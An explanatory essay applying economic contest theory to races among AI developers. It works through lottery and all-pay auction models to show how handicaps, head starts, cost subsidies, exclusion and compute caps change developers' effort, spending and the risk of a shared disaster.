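# When leveling the field among AI developers raises or lowers total risk-taking

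## What a contest is, and what it means to level one

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies competitions in which rivals spend resources trying to win a prize and the losers don't get their spending back. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* describes such competitions in marketing, litigation, job promotions, research and development, elections, war and sport. Much of the theory concerns unequal rivals and how everyone's behavior changes when someone helps the weaker one or holds back the stronger. Over the past decade, researchers have applied the same tools to companies and countries racing to build advanced AI. Unlike most athletes and litigants, these rivals face the danger that the race itself will end in disaster for all of them.

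A government or a philanthropic funder can pay for staff or computing power at an AI developer it trusts to be careful, hoping to make the whole field safer. But the developer's rivals will notice, and they might rush and skip safety work to catch up or stay ahead. Or they might decide they can't win and ease off. Whether the funding was a good idea depends heavily on how the rivals respond.

Governments already make such gifts. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 (LawZero, 2026). Riehl's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will go partly to a Berlin office and partly to dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero is an imperfect example because it may not be in the race. According to The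 Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, its planned system, Scientist AI, is supposed to act as a check on other models. If it only does that, commercial developers have little reason to speed up in response, though they would have more if it became a substitute for their products. Cohere, a commercial developer of language models, is a clearer example. The Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024) presents the money as help in a "competitive global race".

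### Two rules for picking a winner

A contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources they cannot get back for a chance at a prize. Economists call these resources "effort". For an AI developer, effort could be engineers' time or compute (the chips, data centers and electricity it uses). The prize could be commercial leadership or, for a country, a military or political advantage.

A contest success function turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. In *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023) require only that the chances add up to one, and that a contestant's chance does not fall when its own effort counts for more or rise when a rival's does. Two forms recur throughout the literature.

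In a lottery contest, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so one that spends 30 units against a rival's 10 wins with probability 75%. In an all-pay auction, the developer that spends the most effort wins for certain, and the losers don't get their effort back. A developer that spends 30 units would always beat a rival that spends 10, or even 29.

The two contests can be connected by raising each effort to a power r before working out the shares. Setting r = 1 gives the lottery. At r = 2 the developer with 30 units wins 90% of the time, and as r grows without limit the contest becomes an all-pay auction. A low r represents a noisy contest, in which luck matters a lot. AI development probably falls between the lottery and the all-pay auction. Research involves luck, so slightly outspending a rival doesn't guarantee victory, but customers who can switch easily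 to the best model make a small lead worth more than it would be in a lottery.

The leader is the stronger contestant and the laggard the weaker one. A contestant can be stronger because of its ability (the same compute yields a better model), its costs (the same compute costs it less) or its progress so far. Chowdhury and colleagues also count a contestant as stronger when it values the prize more, since it will give up more to win.

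### Handicaps, head starts and subsidies

Leveling is any change that brings the contestants' chances of winning closer together. The three main tools look interchangeable at first, and they aren't.

A handicap is a weight that multiplies a contestant's effort before the efforts are compared. A government choosing an AI supplier could count each point on a capability test as 1.5 points for developers that pass an outside safety audit. A weight above 1 helps the contestant, and a weight below 1 hurts. A handicap can therefore be an advantage here, although the word means a burden in everyday speech.

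A head start is a fixed amount added to a contestant's score regardless of its effort. For example, a large company gives a smaller developer a head start by handing it a finished model to build on, because the model raises the smaller developer's score even if that developer does no further work.

A cost subsidy, such as cheaper compute, cuts what a contestant pays per unit of effort. The Government of Canada (2026) has announced support for 44 projects through its AI Compute Access Fund, after describing the cost of compute as a major barrier for smaller companies. Private firms can also subsidize costs. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) point out in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that cloud providers regularly give different developers different terms, and cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example.

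Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, puts the handicap and the head start into one formula. Each contestant has a score

score = b + a·x^r

where x is its effort, a is the handicap and b the head start. Its chance of winning is its own score divided by the sum of everyone's scores. A cost subsidy doesn't appear in the formula, because it works on the bill and leaves the scoring alone.

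In the lottery with 30 units against 10, three measures would each make the odds even: a handicap of 3 for the laggard, a head start of 20 units, or a subsidy that cuts its price of compute to a third, provided that it spends the same money and so buys 30 units. If the laggard then stops trying, it still wins 40% of the time with the head start but has no chance with the handicap or the subsidy. The head start therefore gives it a quite different incentive to keep working from the other two, even though all three make the odds even. The handicap and the subsidy also differ if the danger comes from the compute that developers actually use, because the handicap changes only how a judge scores the laggard's 10 units, while the subsidy leads it to use 20 more.

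By this standard, a fixed grant is often closer to a head start than to a cost subsidy. Money that buys one computing cluster of fixed size adds to a developer's resources without making the next chip cheaper. A promise to pay half of every future compute bill is a true cost subsidy.

Any of these tools can help the leader as easily as the laggard. *Discrimination in Contests*, by Mealem and Nitzan, uses a single weight that favors the more motivated contestant when it is below 1 and the less motivated one when it is above 1. Helping the laggard levels the contest, at least until the laggard overtakes the leader. Helping the leader makes the contest less level, but an AI funder may well prefer to keep a careful leader in front.

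### Effort, dissipation and risk

Most contest theory assumes a designer who wants the contestants to try as hard as possible, which makes sense for a golf tournament. Chowdhury and colleagues follow this convention, though they note that more effort is a doubtful goal where it involves corruption, harm or waste. So when economists report that leveling "works", they usually mean that contestants tried harder. Among AI developers, more effort could be good or bad, and determining which requires three separate totals.

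Total effort is the sum of all contestants' efforts, measured in units of input such as compute. Rent dissipation is the contestants' total spending as a share of the prize's value. If two developers spend a total of $60 billion competing for a prize worth $100 billion, dissipation is 60%. Total effort can change without dissipation changing. Suppose a government pays half of the laggard's compute bill and the laggard responds by buying twice as much compute. Total effort rises, but dissipation stays the same because the contestants' own spending hasn't changed.

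Total risk is the probability that the race as a whole ends in a disaster that harms everyone, and it is separate from the contest success function. Gan (2026) models both in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. AI developers compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe that starts at any one of them destroys what all of them have at stake. Each developer gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

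Total effort can rise while total risk falls. In a lottery contest where a hasty developer uses 60 units of compute and a careful one uses 20, the hasty one wins three times out of four. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, with probability 20% if the hasty developer wins and 4% if the careful one does, so total risk is 16%. A funder then gives the careful developer another 70 units. If the hasty developer doesn't change its behavior, total effort rises from 80 units to 150, the careful developer wins 60% of the time, and total risk falls to 10.4%.

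The hasty developer may change its behavior. Suppose it abandons some of its testing. Its compute then goes 1.5 times as far, which brings the odds back to even, but the probability of disaster if it wins rises to 30%. Total effort is still 150 units, and total risk is now 17%, slightly higher than it would have been without the funder's money.

These numbers are invented, and they depend heavily on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues treat that assumption as an alternative; in their base case, every developer can cause a disaster, whoever wins. If each developer's probability of causing a disaster stays the same, risk in the base case starts at 23.2%. The gift doesn't change that figure if nobody changes their precautions, because improving the careful developer's odds of winning doesn't make the hasty one less dangerous. If the hasty developer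 then abandons its testing, risk rises to 32.8%. A funder who hopes to lower risk by changing who wins is implicitly assuming that the danger comes mainly from the winner.

How much safety a developer gives up to compete depends partly on the safety-performance trade-off, which is how much safety falls as capability or speed rises. The trade-off can be small, as in Jensen and colleagues' example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In their model, developers divide compute between performance, which decides who wins, and safety, which decides whether there is a disaster, so extra compute can also increase safety.

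How much danger a developer will accept also depends on how much it minds losing. Enmity is how bad a developer thinks a rival's victory would be, on a scale where a shared disaster is 1. A developer with enmity close to 1 will accept a lot of danger to stop a rival, because it thinks the rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster.

### The claim that inequality discourages

The best-known argument for leveling is the discouragement effect, the claim that inequality between contestants lowers effort. The argument is that a laggard with poor odds gains little from spending more, so it spends less. The leader then faces a weaker challenge and spends less too.

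If this held for AI, a funder could conclude that helping a laggard would make every developer compete harder, while helping the leader would ease the competition. But Chowdhury and colleagues call it "debatable" whether inequality triggers the effect and thereby lowers total effort. The claim needs testing, and the answer may well depend on how the contest picks its winner and where the inequality comes from. The argument so far also covers only effort, so a laggard that can't afford more compute might still release a model with less testing.

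### Behind is not the same as careless

A developer's position in the contest is a matter of strength, which is different from its carefulness, meaning what it will give up for safety. The developer in front can be more or less careful than those behind it, though people sometimes talk as if only one of these were possible.

A safety-focused developer gives up more speed for safety than its rivals do, but models define this focus differently. Jensen and colleagues define a safety-conscious developer as one that believes safety is expensive to achieve, and they vary this belief separately from the developer's productivity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival countries, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, that each choose a safety policy between 0 and 1, where 1 is a complete moratorium. Each country chooses how careful to be, but its position in the race is set at the start. Public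 promises are a poor guide to a developer's carefulness or position. Six large companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, doesn't limit how fast they develop.

Crossing position with carefulness gives four kinds of developer, and help means something different for each.

| | Careful | Careless |
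|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Help widens its lead. It may use the slack for safety; its rivals may give up or gamble. | Help widens its lead. It may feel less pressure to rush, but it is also likelier to win. |
| **Laggard** | Help levels the contest. A careful developer wins more often, but the leader may cut corners to stay ahead. | Help levels the contest. A careful leader may have to choose between its lead and its precautions. |

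Few funders mean to help a careless developer, but funders and rival developers can both do so by accident. A compute subsidy open to every company in a country helps careless companies as well as careful ones. A careful leader that publishes its methods helps every laggard catch up, including careless ones. And a careful laggard that slows down on its own improves a careless leader's odds of winning.

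## Two rivals in a lottery contest: who is provoked and who gives up

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the lottery contest, often called the Tullock contest, in 1980. With only two contestants, we can use simple algebra to work out how hard each one tries and how each responds when the other gets help. Roughly speaking, helping the laggard makes the leader work harder, and helping the leader makes the laggard ease off.

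The lottery is a natural model of research, despite its name. *Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) presents a version, adapted from Fullerton and McAfee, in which each unit of effort gives a contestant one independent draw from the same pool of possible results, and the best single draw wins. A contestant's chance of winning is then its share of all the draws. This model fits AI research if each unit of compute allows one more equally promising experiment and the best experiment determines who wins, but it fits less well if one huge experiment can find things that many small ones can't.

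### How much each rival spends

Suppose that two AI developers compete for a prize worth $3 billion. A unit of compute costs the leader $1 billion and the laggard $3 billion, and they are otherwise identical. Call the prize V, the unit costs c1 and c2, and the efforts x1 and x2, where 1 is the leader. The leader's expected profit is

V·x1/(x1 + x2) − c1·x1

The leader should keep buying compute until a little more would add as much to its costs as to its expected winnings. Extra compute raises its chance of winning at a rate of x2/(x1 + x2)², so it stops where

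V·x2/(x1 + x2)² = c1

and by the same reasoning the laggard stops where

V·x1/(x1 + x2)² = c2

An equilibrium is a pair of efforts that satisfies both conditions, so neither developer wants to change its effort given the other's. Dividing the second condition by the first gives x1/x2 = c2/c1, so the leader buys three times as much compute as the laggard.

To find the amounts, it helps to define each developer's effective value as the prize divided by its unit cost: v1 = V/c1 and v2 = V/c2. This is the number of units it could buy for the full value of the prize, which is 3 for the leader and 1 for the laggard. Dividing each condition by V and adding the two gives 1/(x1 + x2) = 1/v1 + 1/v2, and therefore

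total effort = v1·v2/(v1 + v2)

The developers' shares of this total are in the ratio v1 to v2, so

x1 = v1²·v2/(v1 + v2)²  and  x2 = v2²·v1/(v1 + v2)²

In the example, total effort is 0.75 units. The leader buys 0.56 and the laggard 0.19, and the leader wins 75% of the time.

Both developers spend the same amount of money, about $0.56 billion, because the laggard buys a third as much compute at three times the price. Multiplying each developer's condition by its own effort shows that each spends V·p1·p2, where p1 and p2 are the two chances of winning. Rent dissipation is therefore 2·p1·p2, which is 37.5% here. If both developers value the prize equally, dissipation in a two-player lottery depends only on the odds and peaks at 50% when the odds are even.

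### Weighting the leader's effort

Now let a government apply a handicap a to the leader's effort, so that the leader's chance of winning becomes a·x1/(a·x1 + x2). Solving the contest again gives

total effort = a·v1·v2·(v1 + v2)/(a·v1 + v2)²

The leader still buys three times as much compute as the laggard, whatever the handicap, because the handicap changes the value of extra compute to both developers in the same proportion. But the leader's odds of winning are now a·v1 to v2. Total effort peaks at (v1 + v2)/4, when a = v2/v1 and the odds are even.

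In the example, total effort peaks at a = 1/3, where it rises from 0.75 to 1.00, with the leader at 0.75 and the laggard at 0.25. Dissipation rises to 50%. If the government instead favors the leader with a = 3, the leader wins 90% of the time, total effort falls to 0.36 and dissipation falls to 18%. If it favors the laggard too heavily, with a = 1/9, the laggard wins 75% of the time and total effort is back at 0.75.

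In this model, both developers work harder if a handicap brings the odds closer to even, and both ease off if it moves them further from even. A handicap is therefore a strange tool for a government that trusts the leader and wants it to stay ahead by doing more research. Favoring the leader's effort keeps it ahead, but the leader then does 0.27 units of research rather than 0.56.

Nti (2004), in *Maximum efforts in contests with asymmetric valuations*, works out which design gets the most total effort from two unequal players. For a class of contests that includes the lottery, the best design weights efforts according to how much the players value the prize, discounting the effort of the player who values it more so that this player competes vigorously instead of coasting. Franke (2012), in *Affirmative action in contest games*, asks what happens if an organizer neutralizes a disadvantage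 because it is unfair, and finds that with two players this also raises effort, though it may not with more. His results also hold when the organizer has imperfect information, which matters because no government knows exactly what a unit of progress costs each AI developer.

Even for a designer who wants effort, complete leveling isn't always best. Mealem and Nitzan discuss a designer who taxes one contestant's winnings to pay for a bonus on the other's, and who must break even on average. In a lottery between contestants who value the prize differently, the tax that produces the most effort narrows the gap between them without closing it, and produces more effort than the best handicap. Because the leader wins more often than the laggard, each dollar of tax on the leader's prize can pay for more than a dollar of bonus on the laggard's, which raises the prizes' combined value. That advantage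 disappears as the odds approach even.

Handicaps are also hard to apply in practice, because the formula multiplies effort, but a government usually sees only results, such as a model's test score, and not the compute behind them. Kirkegaard argues that adjusting the scoring of results is more realistic, and that the best adjustment then generally leaves the contest uneven.

In this model, the handicap that makes the odds even is the worst choice for a funder who wants a slower race.

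### Cutting one developer's costs

A cost subsidy has different effects, because it gives the developer that receives it a reason to buy more compute whatever its odds of winning. If a funder pays half of the laggard's compute bill, the laggard's unit cost falls from $3 billion to $1.5 billion, and it raises its effort from 0.19 to 0.48. The leader responds by raising its effort from 0.56 to 0.72, though its own costs have not changed. Total effort rises from 0.75 to 1.20.

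If the funder halves the leader's cost instead, the leader's effort rises from 0.56 to 0.73 and the laggard's falls from 0.19 to 0.12. Total effort still rises to 0.86, because the leader adds more than the laggard cuts. But dissipation falls to about 24% because the contest is more lopsided.

| Change | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort | Leader's chance of winning | Rent dissipation |
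|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75% | 37.5% |
| Handicap of 1/3 on the leader | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| Handicap of 3 on the leader | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 90% | 18% |
| Handicap of 1/9 on the leader | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 25% | 37.5% |
| Laggard's cost halved | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 60% | 48% |
| Leader's cost halved | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 86% | 24% |
| Leader's cost doubled | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 60% | 48% |

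The last row shows what would happen if a government taxed the leader's compute at 100%. The odds and the dissipation are the same as when a funder halves the laggard's cost, but the developers use only half as much compute. So even in a model this simple, knowing that the field has been leveled isn't enough to predict total effort, which also depends on whether the laggard's cost fell or the leader's rose.

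Dissipation also leaves out the funder's money. When the funder pays half of the laggard's bill, the two developers spend $1.44 billion between them and the funder adds $0.72 billion. Total spending is then 72% of the prize's value, compared with 48% for the developers alone.

### Why the leader fights and the laggard retreats

Each developer's response to the subsidies depends on how much a little extra compute is worth to it. Before any subsidy, extra compute is worth $1 billion per unit to the leader, which is exactly what the leader pays. If the laggard then increases its compute to 0.48 units and the leader stays where it was, the race is closer and extra compute is worth about $1.3 billion per unit to the leader, so the leader buys more. For the laggard, extra compute is initially worth $3 billion per unit, which is also what it pays. If the leader increases its compute to 0.73 units,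 the laggard is less likely to win and extra compute is worth only about $2.6 billion per unit to it, so it cuts back.

In general, a small increase in the laggard's effort changes the value of extra effort to the leader in proportion to

(x1 − x2)/(x1 + x2)³

which is positive as long as the leader is ahead. For the laggard the sign flips. Economists say that the leader treats efforts as strategic complements, meaning that it answers effort with effort, and that the laggard treats them as strategic substitutes, meaning that it answers effort with retreat. Kirkegaard traces this rule to Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*.

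These responses weaken the effect of funding a careful laggard and strengthen the effect of funding a careful leader. If the leader didn't react to the laggard's subsidy, the laggard's chance of winning would rise from 25% to 47%. Because the leader competes harder, it rises only to 40%. A subsidy to the leader would raise the leader's chance from 75% to 82% if the laggard didn't react, but the laggard competes less hard, so it rises to 86%.

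As the laggard's costs fall, the leader's effort rises to a peak of 0.75, where their costs are equal. If the laggard's costs fall further, the old leader's effort declines because it is now less likely to win than its rival. But its effort returns to the original 0.56 only when the other developer's unit cost has fallen from $3 billion to about $0.33 billion, a ninefold cut. Most realistic subsidies to a laggard will therefore probably provoke the leader into more effort than it made before.

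The laggard's retreat has a limit too. It never quits completely in this contest, because a tiny effort costs little and always has some chance of winning. Even if the leader's costs fell by 90%, the laggard would still buy about 0.03 units and win about 3% of the time.

The rule also holds outside the lottery. Kirkegaard proves it for a large family of noisy two-player contests, provided that either contestant could match the other's whole range of possible results with the right amount of effort, though this may be much harder for one than for the other. In all of these contests, weakening the laggard makes both contestants work less. Strengthening the leader makes the leader work more and the laggard less, so the change in total effort isn't predictable in general.

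The condition could easily fail in AI. If one developer refines a known method while its rival bets on an unusual one, the rival's results will vary more, and extra spending cannot turn one approach into the other. The stronger developer may then no longer work harder when its rival does. Kirkegaard shows that the rule still holds when one contestant has both the more productive technology and the stronger incentive to use it, but does not extend it to every case. The rule is a reasonable first guess for a leader and a laggard doing broadly similar research. I would rely on it less for a small laboratory with a radically different approach.

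### Moving first

So far the developers have chosen their efforts at the same time. Dixit asked what happens when one of them can commit first, for example by signing a long contract for computing power before its rival has decided what to buy. He found that if the favorite moves first, it commits to more effort than it would have chosen otherwise, and if the underdog does, it commits to less. In both cases, the aim is to make the rival try less hard.

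In the example, a leader that moves first buys 1 unit instead of 0.56. The laggard's best response is then to buy nothing, so the leader wins for certain and its expected profit rises from about $1.69 billion to $2 billion. This is the only case so far in which the laggard gives up. A laggard that moves first buys only 0.08 units instead of 0.19. Its chance of winning drops to one in six, but the leader cuts back to 0.42 units and the laggard saves enough money that its expected profit rises from $0.19 billion to $0.25 billion.

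A laggard that expects to provoke the leader therefore has a reason to keep its ambitions small and to make sure the leader knows it. A large, well-publicized grant works against this because it commits the laggard to the kind of challenge it would have avoided.

*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) tested these predictions in a laboratory contest and found partial support. Favorites who moved first committed to more effort than the simultaneous equilibrium predicts, and underdogs often chose the best response. Participants also used up a significantly larger share of the prize than in the simultaneous equilibrium. In theory, letting the leader commit first can raise or lower that share. When the laggard's costs are three times the leader's, it lowers the share from 37.5% to 33% because the laggard drops out. When the laggard's costs are only one and a half times the leader's,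 it raises the share from 48% to 56% because the laggard stays in and the leader spends heavily to suppress the laggard's effort.

### Why a head start does less

Suppose a funder gives the laggard a head start of 0.1 units of compute. The laggard had planned to use 0.19 units, so it now buys 0.09 and ends up with the same total. Each side's odds of winning stay the same, so the leader has no reason to respond. The only change is that the laggard saves $0.3 billion.

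This continues until the gift exceeds what the laggard would have bought anyway. The laggard then buys nothing, and the leader competes against the gift alone. A gift of 0.75 units makes the odds even and raises the leader's effort to 0.75. Since the laggard contributes no effort, total effort is also 0.75, the same as with no gift, whereas the handicap that makes the odds even raises it to 1.00. Franke, Leininger and Wasser (2018), in *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, prove more generally that in a lottery, no combination of head starts and handicaps produces more effort than the best handicaps alone. They explain that a favored player uses a head start in place of its own effort, and has less reason to do this with a handicap. In the all-pay auction, however, they find that head starts beat handicaps.

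Some evidence from outside the model fits this pattern. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a Brazilian public university that added 30 bonus points to the admission scores of applicants from public high schools, and 10 more for those from disadvantaged backgrounds. More public school students got in, but their test performance didn't improve significantly, while private school applicants did marginally better. This is consistent with a head start changing who wins without making its recipients work harder, although university admission has far more than two contestants.

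For AI funders, the result suggests that a small fixed grant may neither help a laggard nor provoke its rivals. But this depends on the strong assumption that the laggard could already buy as much compute as it wanted at the going price. A nonprofit or a young company often can't. If lack of money had kept the laggard at 0.05 units, a gift of 0.1 would increase what it does, and the leader would respond as it does to a subsidy. When the gift is compute, total effort can also understate the compute in use, because it counts only what the contestants put in themselves. With a gift of 0.75 units, the developers' own effort is the same as before, but twice as much compute may be running.

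### Effort without a choice about safety

Subsidizing a careful laggard makes a careless leader work harder, while subsidizing a careful leader makes a careless laggard work less. These results are about effort, and developers in the lottery contest can't choose to be unsafe, so the results don't show that funders should back careful leaders and leave careful laggards alone. Each developer decides only how much compute to buy, with no distinction between compute for training a more capable model and compute for testing it. The leader's increase from 0.56 to 0.72 units could be for either. When the laggard's odds get worse, it can save money only by buying less compute, not by skipping tests and using the savings to keep up.

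## The all-pay auction: handicapping, capping or excluding the leader

The lottery overstates the laggard's chance of winning if customers all switch to the best model, however small its lead. The all-pay auction, in which the developer who exerts the most effort is certain to win, fits this case better. Economists use it widely to model research races, as Baye, Kovenock and de Vries note in *The all-pay auction with complete information* (1996). Some of the lottery's results also hold in the auction, while others reverse. For example, a tax on the leader's compute lowers total effort in the lottery but raises it in the auction.

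### Why neither developer can settle on an amount

As before, the leader pays $1 billion per unit of compute and has an effective value of 3 units, while the laggard pays $3 billion and has an effective value of 1 unit. No pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium. If the leader plans to use 0.5 units, the laggard can beat it with 0.51, and the leader would then prefer 0.52. This continues until the leader reaches 1 unit, where the laggard can't win without spending more than the prize is worth. The laggard then gives up. Without opposition, the leader doesn't need a whole unit, so it cuts back to almost nothing and the laggard returns.

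The equilibrium is therefore mixed, meaning that each developer draws its effort at random from a probability distribution. Kaplan and Wettstein derive the profits in a 2006 comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*. The laggard never uses more than v2 units, so the leader can guarantee itself a profit of v1 − v2 by using v2. To earn more, the leader would have to keep its effort below v2, and the laggard could then profitably outbid it. The laggard's expected profit is zero.

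Let F1(x) be the probability that the leader uses x units or fewer, and F2(x) the same for the laggard. A developer is willing to draw from a range of efforts only if they all give it the same expected profit, so for every x between 0 and v2

v2·F1(x) − x = 0  and  v1·F2(x) − x = v1 − v2

The first condition gives F1(x) = x/v2, which means that the leader draws its effort evenly from 0 to v2. The second gives F2(x) = 1 − v2/v1 + x/v1, so the laggard stays out with probability 1 − v2/v1 and otherwise draws evenly from the same range. The average efforts are v2/2 for the leader and v2²/(2·v1) for the laggard, and therefore

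expected total effort = (v2/2)·(1 + v2/v1)

In the example, the leader averages 0.5 units. The laggard stays out two-thirds of the time and averages 0.17, for a total of 0.67. The leader wins five times out of six. Each developer spends $0.5 billion on average, so dissipation is 33%.

AI companies don't set their compute budgets at random, so the random bids in the model are more realistically read as meaning that rivals can't predict each other's commitments, and that a developer with predictable plans would be at a disadvantage. The averages describe many such races, and any single race could be much faster or slower.

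### Subsidies and handicaps

The leader's distribution depends only on v2, because in equilibrium it must leave the laggard indifferent between competing and staying out. A stronger leader therefore doesn't work harder, so some results differ surprisingly from those of the lottery.

| Change | Total effort, lottery | Total effort, all-pay | Leader's chance of winning, all-pay | Rent dissipation, all-pay |
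|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.67 | 83% | 33% |
| Leader's cost halved | 0.86 | 0.58 | 92% | 17% |
| Leader's cost doubled | 0.60 | 0.83 | 67% | 67% |
| Laggard's cost halved | 1.20 | 1.67 | 67% | 67% |
| Handicap of 1/3 on the leader | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% | 100% |
| Head start of 2 units for the laggard | 0.45 | 2.67 | 83% | 100% |

If a funder halves the leader's cost, the leader's average effort stays at 0.5 units, while the laggard's falls from 0.17 to 0.08. If a government doubles the leader's cost with a tax, the leader's average effort again stays at 0.5, but the laggard's rises from 0.17 to 0.33. A subsidy that halves the laggard's cost doubles the leader's average effort, from 0.5 to 1.0, whereas in the lottery the leader's effort rises by less than a third.

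So a funder who wants less total effort has a stronger case for backing a careful leader in a winner-take-all race than in a lottery. The subsidy doesn't increase the leader's effort in the race, whereas in a lottery it increases the leader's effort by more than the laggard cuts.

The leveling handicap counts each of the leader's units as a third of a unit. The highest score worth reaching is then the same for both developers, and neither has a reason to stay out. The leader picks its effort at random between 0 and 3 units and the laggard between 0 and 1, with every level in each range equally likely, so total effort averages 2.0 units. Each expects to spend as much as it expects to win, so the contest uses up the whole prize. The same handicap in the lottery produces half as much effort and dissipation.

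Without any handicap, the lottery produces slightly more effort in this example. Mealem and Nitzan report that this happens whenever the leader values the prize more than 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times as much as the laggard does, because the laggard then stays out of an all-pay auction so often. But Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan (2010), in *Political Culture and Discrimination in Contests*, show that a designer who can choose the handicap always prefers the all-pay auction to a lottery, or to any noisier contest with an exponent r below 1. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2012), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests*, extend the comparison with the lottery to any number of contestants. The best handicaps in the all-pay auction put the two strongest contestants on equal terms and leave everyone else out. They always produce more effort than the best-designed lottery, even though the lottery attracts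 at least three active contestants.

However, total effort can peak between the lottery and the all-pay auction. Mealem and Nitzan also report that if a designer can choose r but can't favor anyone, some value below 2 produces more total effort than the all-pay auction whenever the contestants are unequal. In the example, the best r is about 1.25, which gives a total of roughly 0.81. A race only a little more decisive than a lottery could therefore be the most intense, at least when nobody is adjusting the odds.

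### A head start that changes nobody's odds

In the lottery, a small head start lets the laggard spend less and doesn't change the leader's effort. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) studies an all-pay auction in which a politician gives the strongest lobbyist the prize only if it outbids every rival by a fixed margin, which amounts to a head start for the rivals. By contrast with the lottery, the paper finds that the strongest lobbyist adds the margin to its bid, everyone else bids as before, and each lobbyist's chance of winning stays the same.

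If a funder gives the laggard a head start of 0.1 units, the leader's average effort rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the laggard still wins one time in six. Larger head starts have the same effect up to 2 units, where the leader's expected profit reaches zero and total effort reaches 2.67. Beyond 2 units the leader sometimes stays out, and beyond 3 it never competes.

This changes the case for giving a lagging AI developer a finished model to build on. In a winner-take-all race, the gift makes the leader work harder to stay ahead, possibly several times as hard, but each developer's odds of winning stay the same. The gift therefore doesn't count as leveling under the definition used here, and a funder who looked only at who won would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

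### Barring the leader

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, found that a politician who wants to collect as much as possible from lobbyists may do best to exclude those who value the prize most. Suppose three contestants have effective values of 3, 1 and 1. If all of them can compete, total effort is at most 0.67. There are many equilibria, which differ in how much each of the two weaker contestants competes against the leader, and total effort is highest when only one of them does. If the politician excludes the leader, the two remaining contestants are equally matched and average 0.5 each, which raises total effort to 1.0.

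All of the increase comes from the laggards, whose combined effort rises from about 0.17 to 1.0 because the strongest contestant's presence no longer discourages them. The effect is the same if that contestant leaves voluntarily, so a careful AI developer that quits a winner-take-all race to slow it down could speed it up.

Barring the leader raises total effort only if the two remaining rivals are well matched and the highest effort always wins. If the third contestant's effective value is below about 0.76, barring the leader lowers total effort, because the second contestant can then dominate the third much as the leader dominated them both. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that the exclusion principle doesn't apply to the lottery, where barring the leader in this example cuts total effort from 0.86 to 0.50. A designer who can set margins or handicaps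 also has no reason to exclude the leader. In Gale and Stegeman's model, the politician never bars the strongest lobbyist, because a well-chosen margin extracts more from it, and Franke and colleagues reach the same conclusion for handicaps.

The laboratory evidence is unfavorable to exclusion too. In *Exclusion in all-pay auctions*, Fehr and Schmid (2018) found that excluding the strongest bidder didn't raise revenue even where theory predicts it should, because the strongest bidders sacrificed much of their expected profit. If real leaders also compete harder than they need to, excluding one removes more effort from the race than the theory predicts.

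### Capping everyone's effort

A cap on effort can speed up a race instead of slowing it, as Che and Gale showed in the original *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998). In their all-pay auction, nobody can bid above a limit m, and if both sides bid the same amount, each has an even chance of winning.

If m is below v2/2, both contestants bid exactly m. The laggard wins half the time by matching the leader, so its expected winnings are v2/2, which is more than its bid. The leader can no longer outbid the laggard and would lose for certain if it bid less. Total effort is therefore 2m.

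In the example, a cap just under 0.5 raises total effort from 0.67 to about 1.0. The leader's average effort stays close to 0.5, while the laggard's rises from 0.17 to nearly 0.5, and the laggard's chance of winning rises from 17% to 50%. Dissipation doubles to 67%. Any cap between 0.33 and 0.5 raises total effort, and a cap below 0.33 lowers it. A cap between 0.5 and 1 changes the pattern of efforts but not the average total or the odds of winning.

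More contestants make the problem worse. Che and Gale show that a tight enough cap brings in contestants who would otherwise stay out. With effective values of 3, 1 and 1, a cap just under 0.33 leads all three to bid the maximum, and the total is again about 1.0. The same cap would leave total effort unchanged if there were only one laggard, but with two it raises total effort by half.

These results assume a rigid cap. Kaplan and Wettstein point out that people often get around caps at a price. The University of Oregon, for instance, kept to strict rules on recruiting college athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room. Kaplan and Wettstein show that if both contestants face the same costs and can exceed the cap by paying more, total effort falls while expected spending (dissipation) and the odds of winning stay the same. The bigger spender still wins, so each side has the same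 reason to spend as before, though its money buys less effort.

In their 2006 reply, Che and Gale drop the assumption of equal costs. If a soft cap raises the stronger side's costs more than the weaker side's, the contest becomes closer and expected spending rises after all. In one of their cases, contestants use two inputs and only one is capped. The stronger contestant relies more on the capped input, so it has to switch to a worse substitute while its rival does not. An AI developer whose lead depends on huge training runs would be in this position under a compute limit, and might spend more on researchers or data instead.

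### From bid caps to compute limits

Che and Gale suggest that limits on research spending could raise total spending and make an innovation arrive sooner. In AI, a compute limit that mainly constrains the leader can likewise increase total spending in a winner-take-all race, because it gives the laggard a reason to compete. But the result shows only that such an increase is possible, and it depends on many conditions.

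One condition for this perverse effect is that a small advantage decides the race. Fang shows that caps don't have the effect in the lottery. There, a cap of 0.5 lowers the leader's effort from 0.56 to 0.5 and raises the laggard's only from 0.19 to 0.21, so total effort falls from 0.75 to 0.71.

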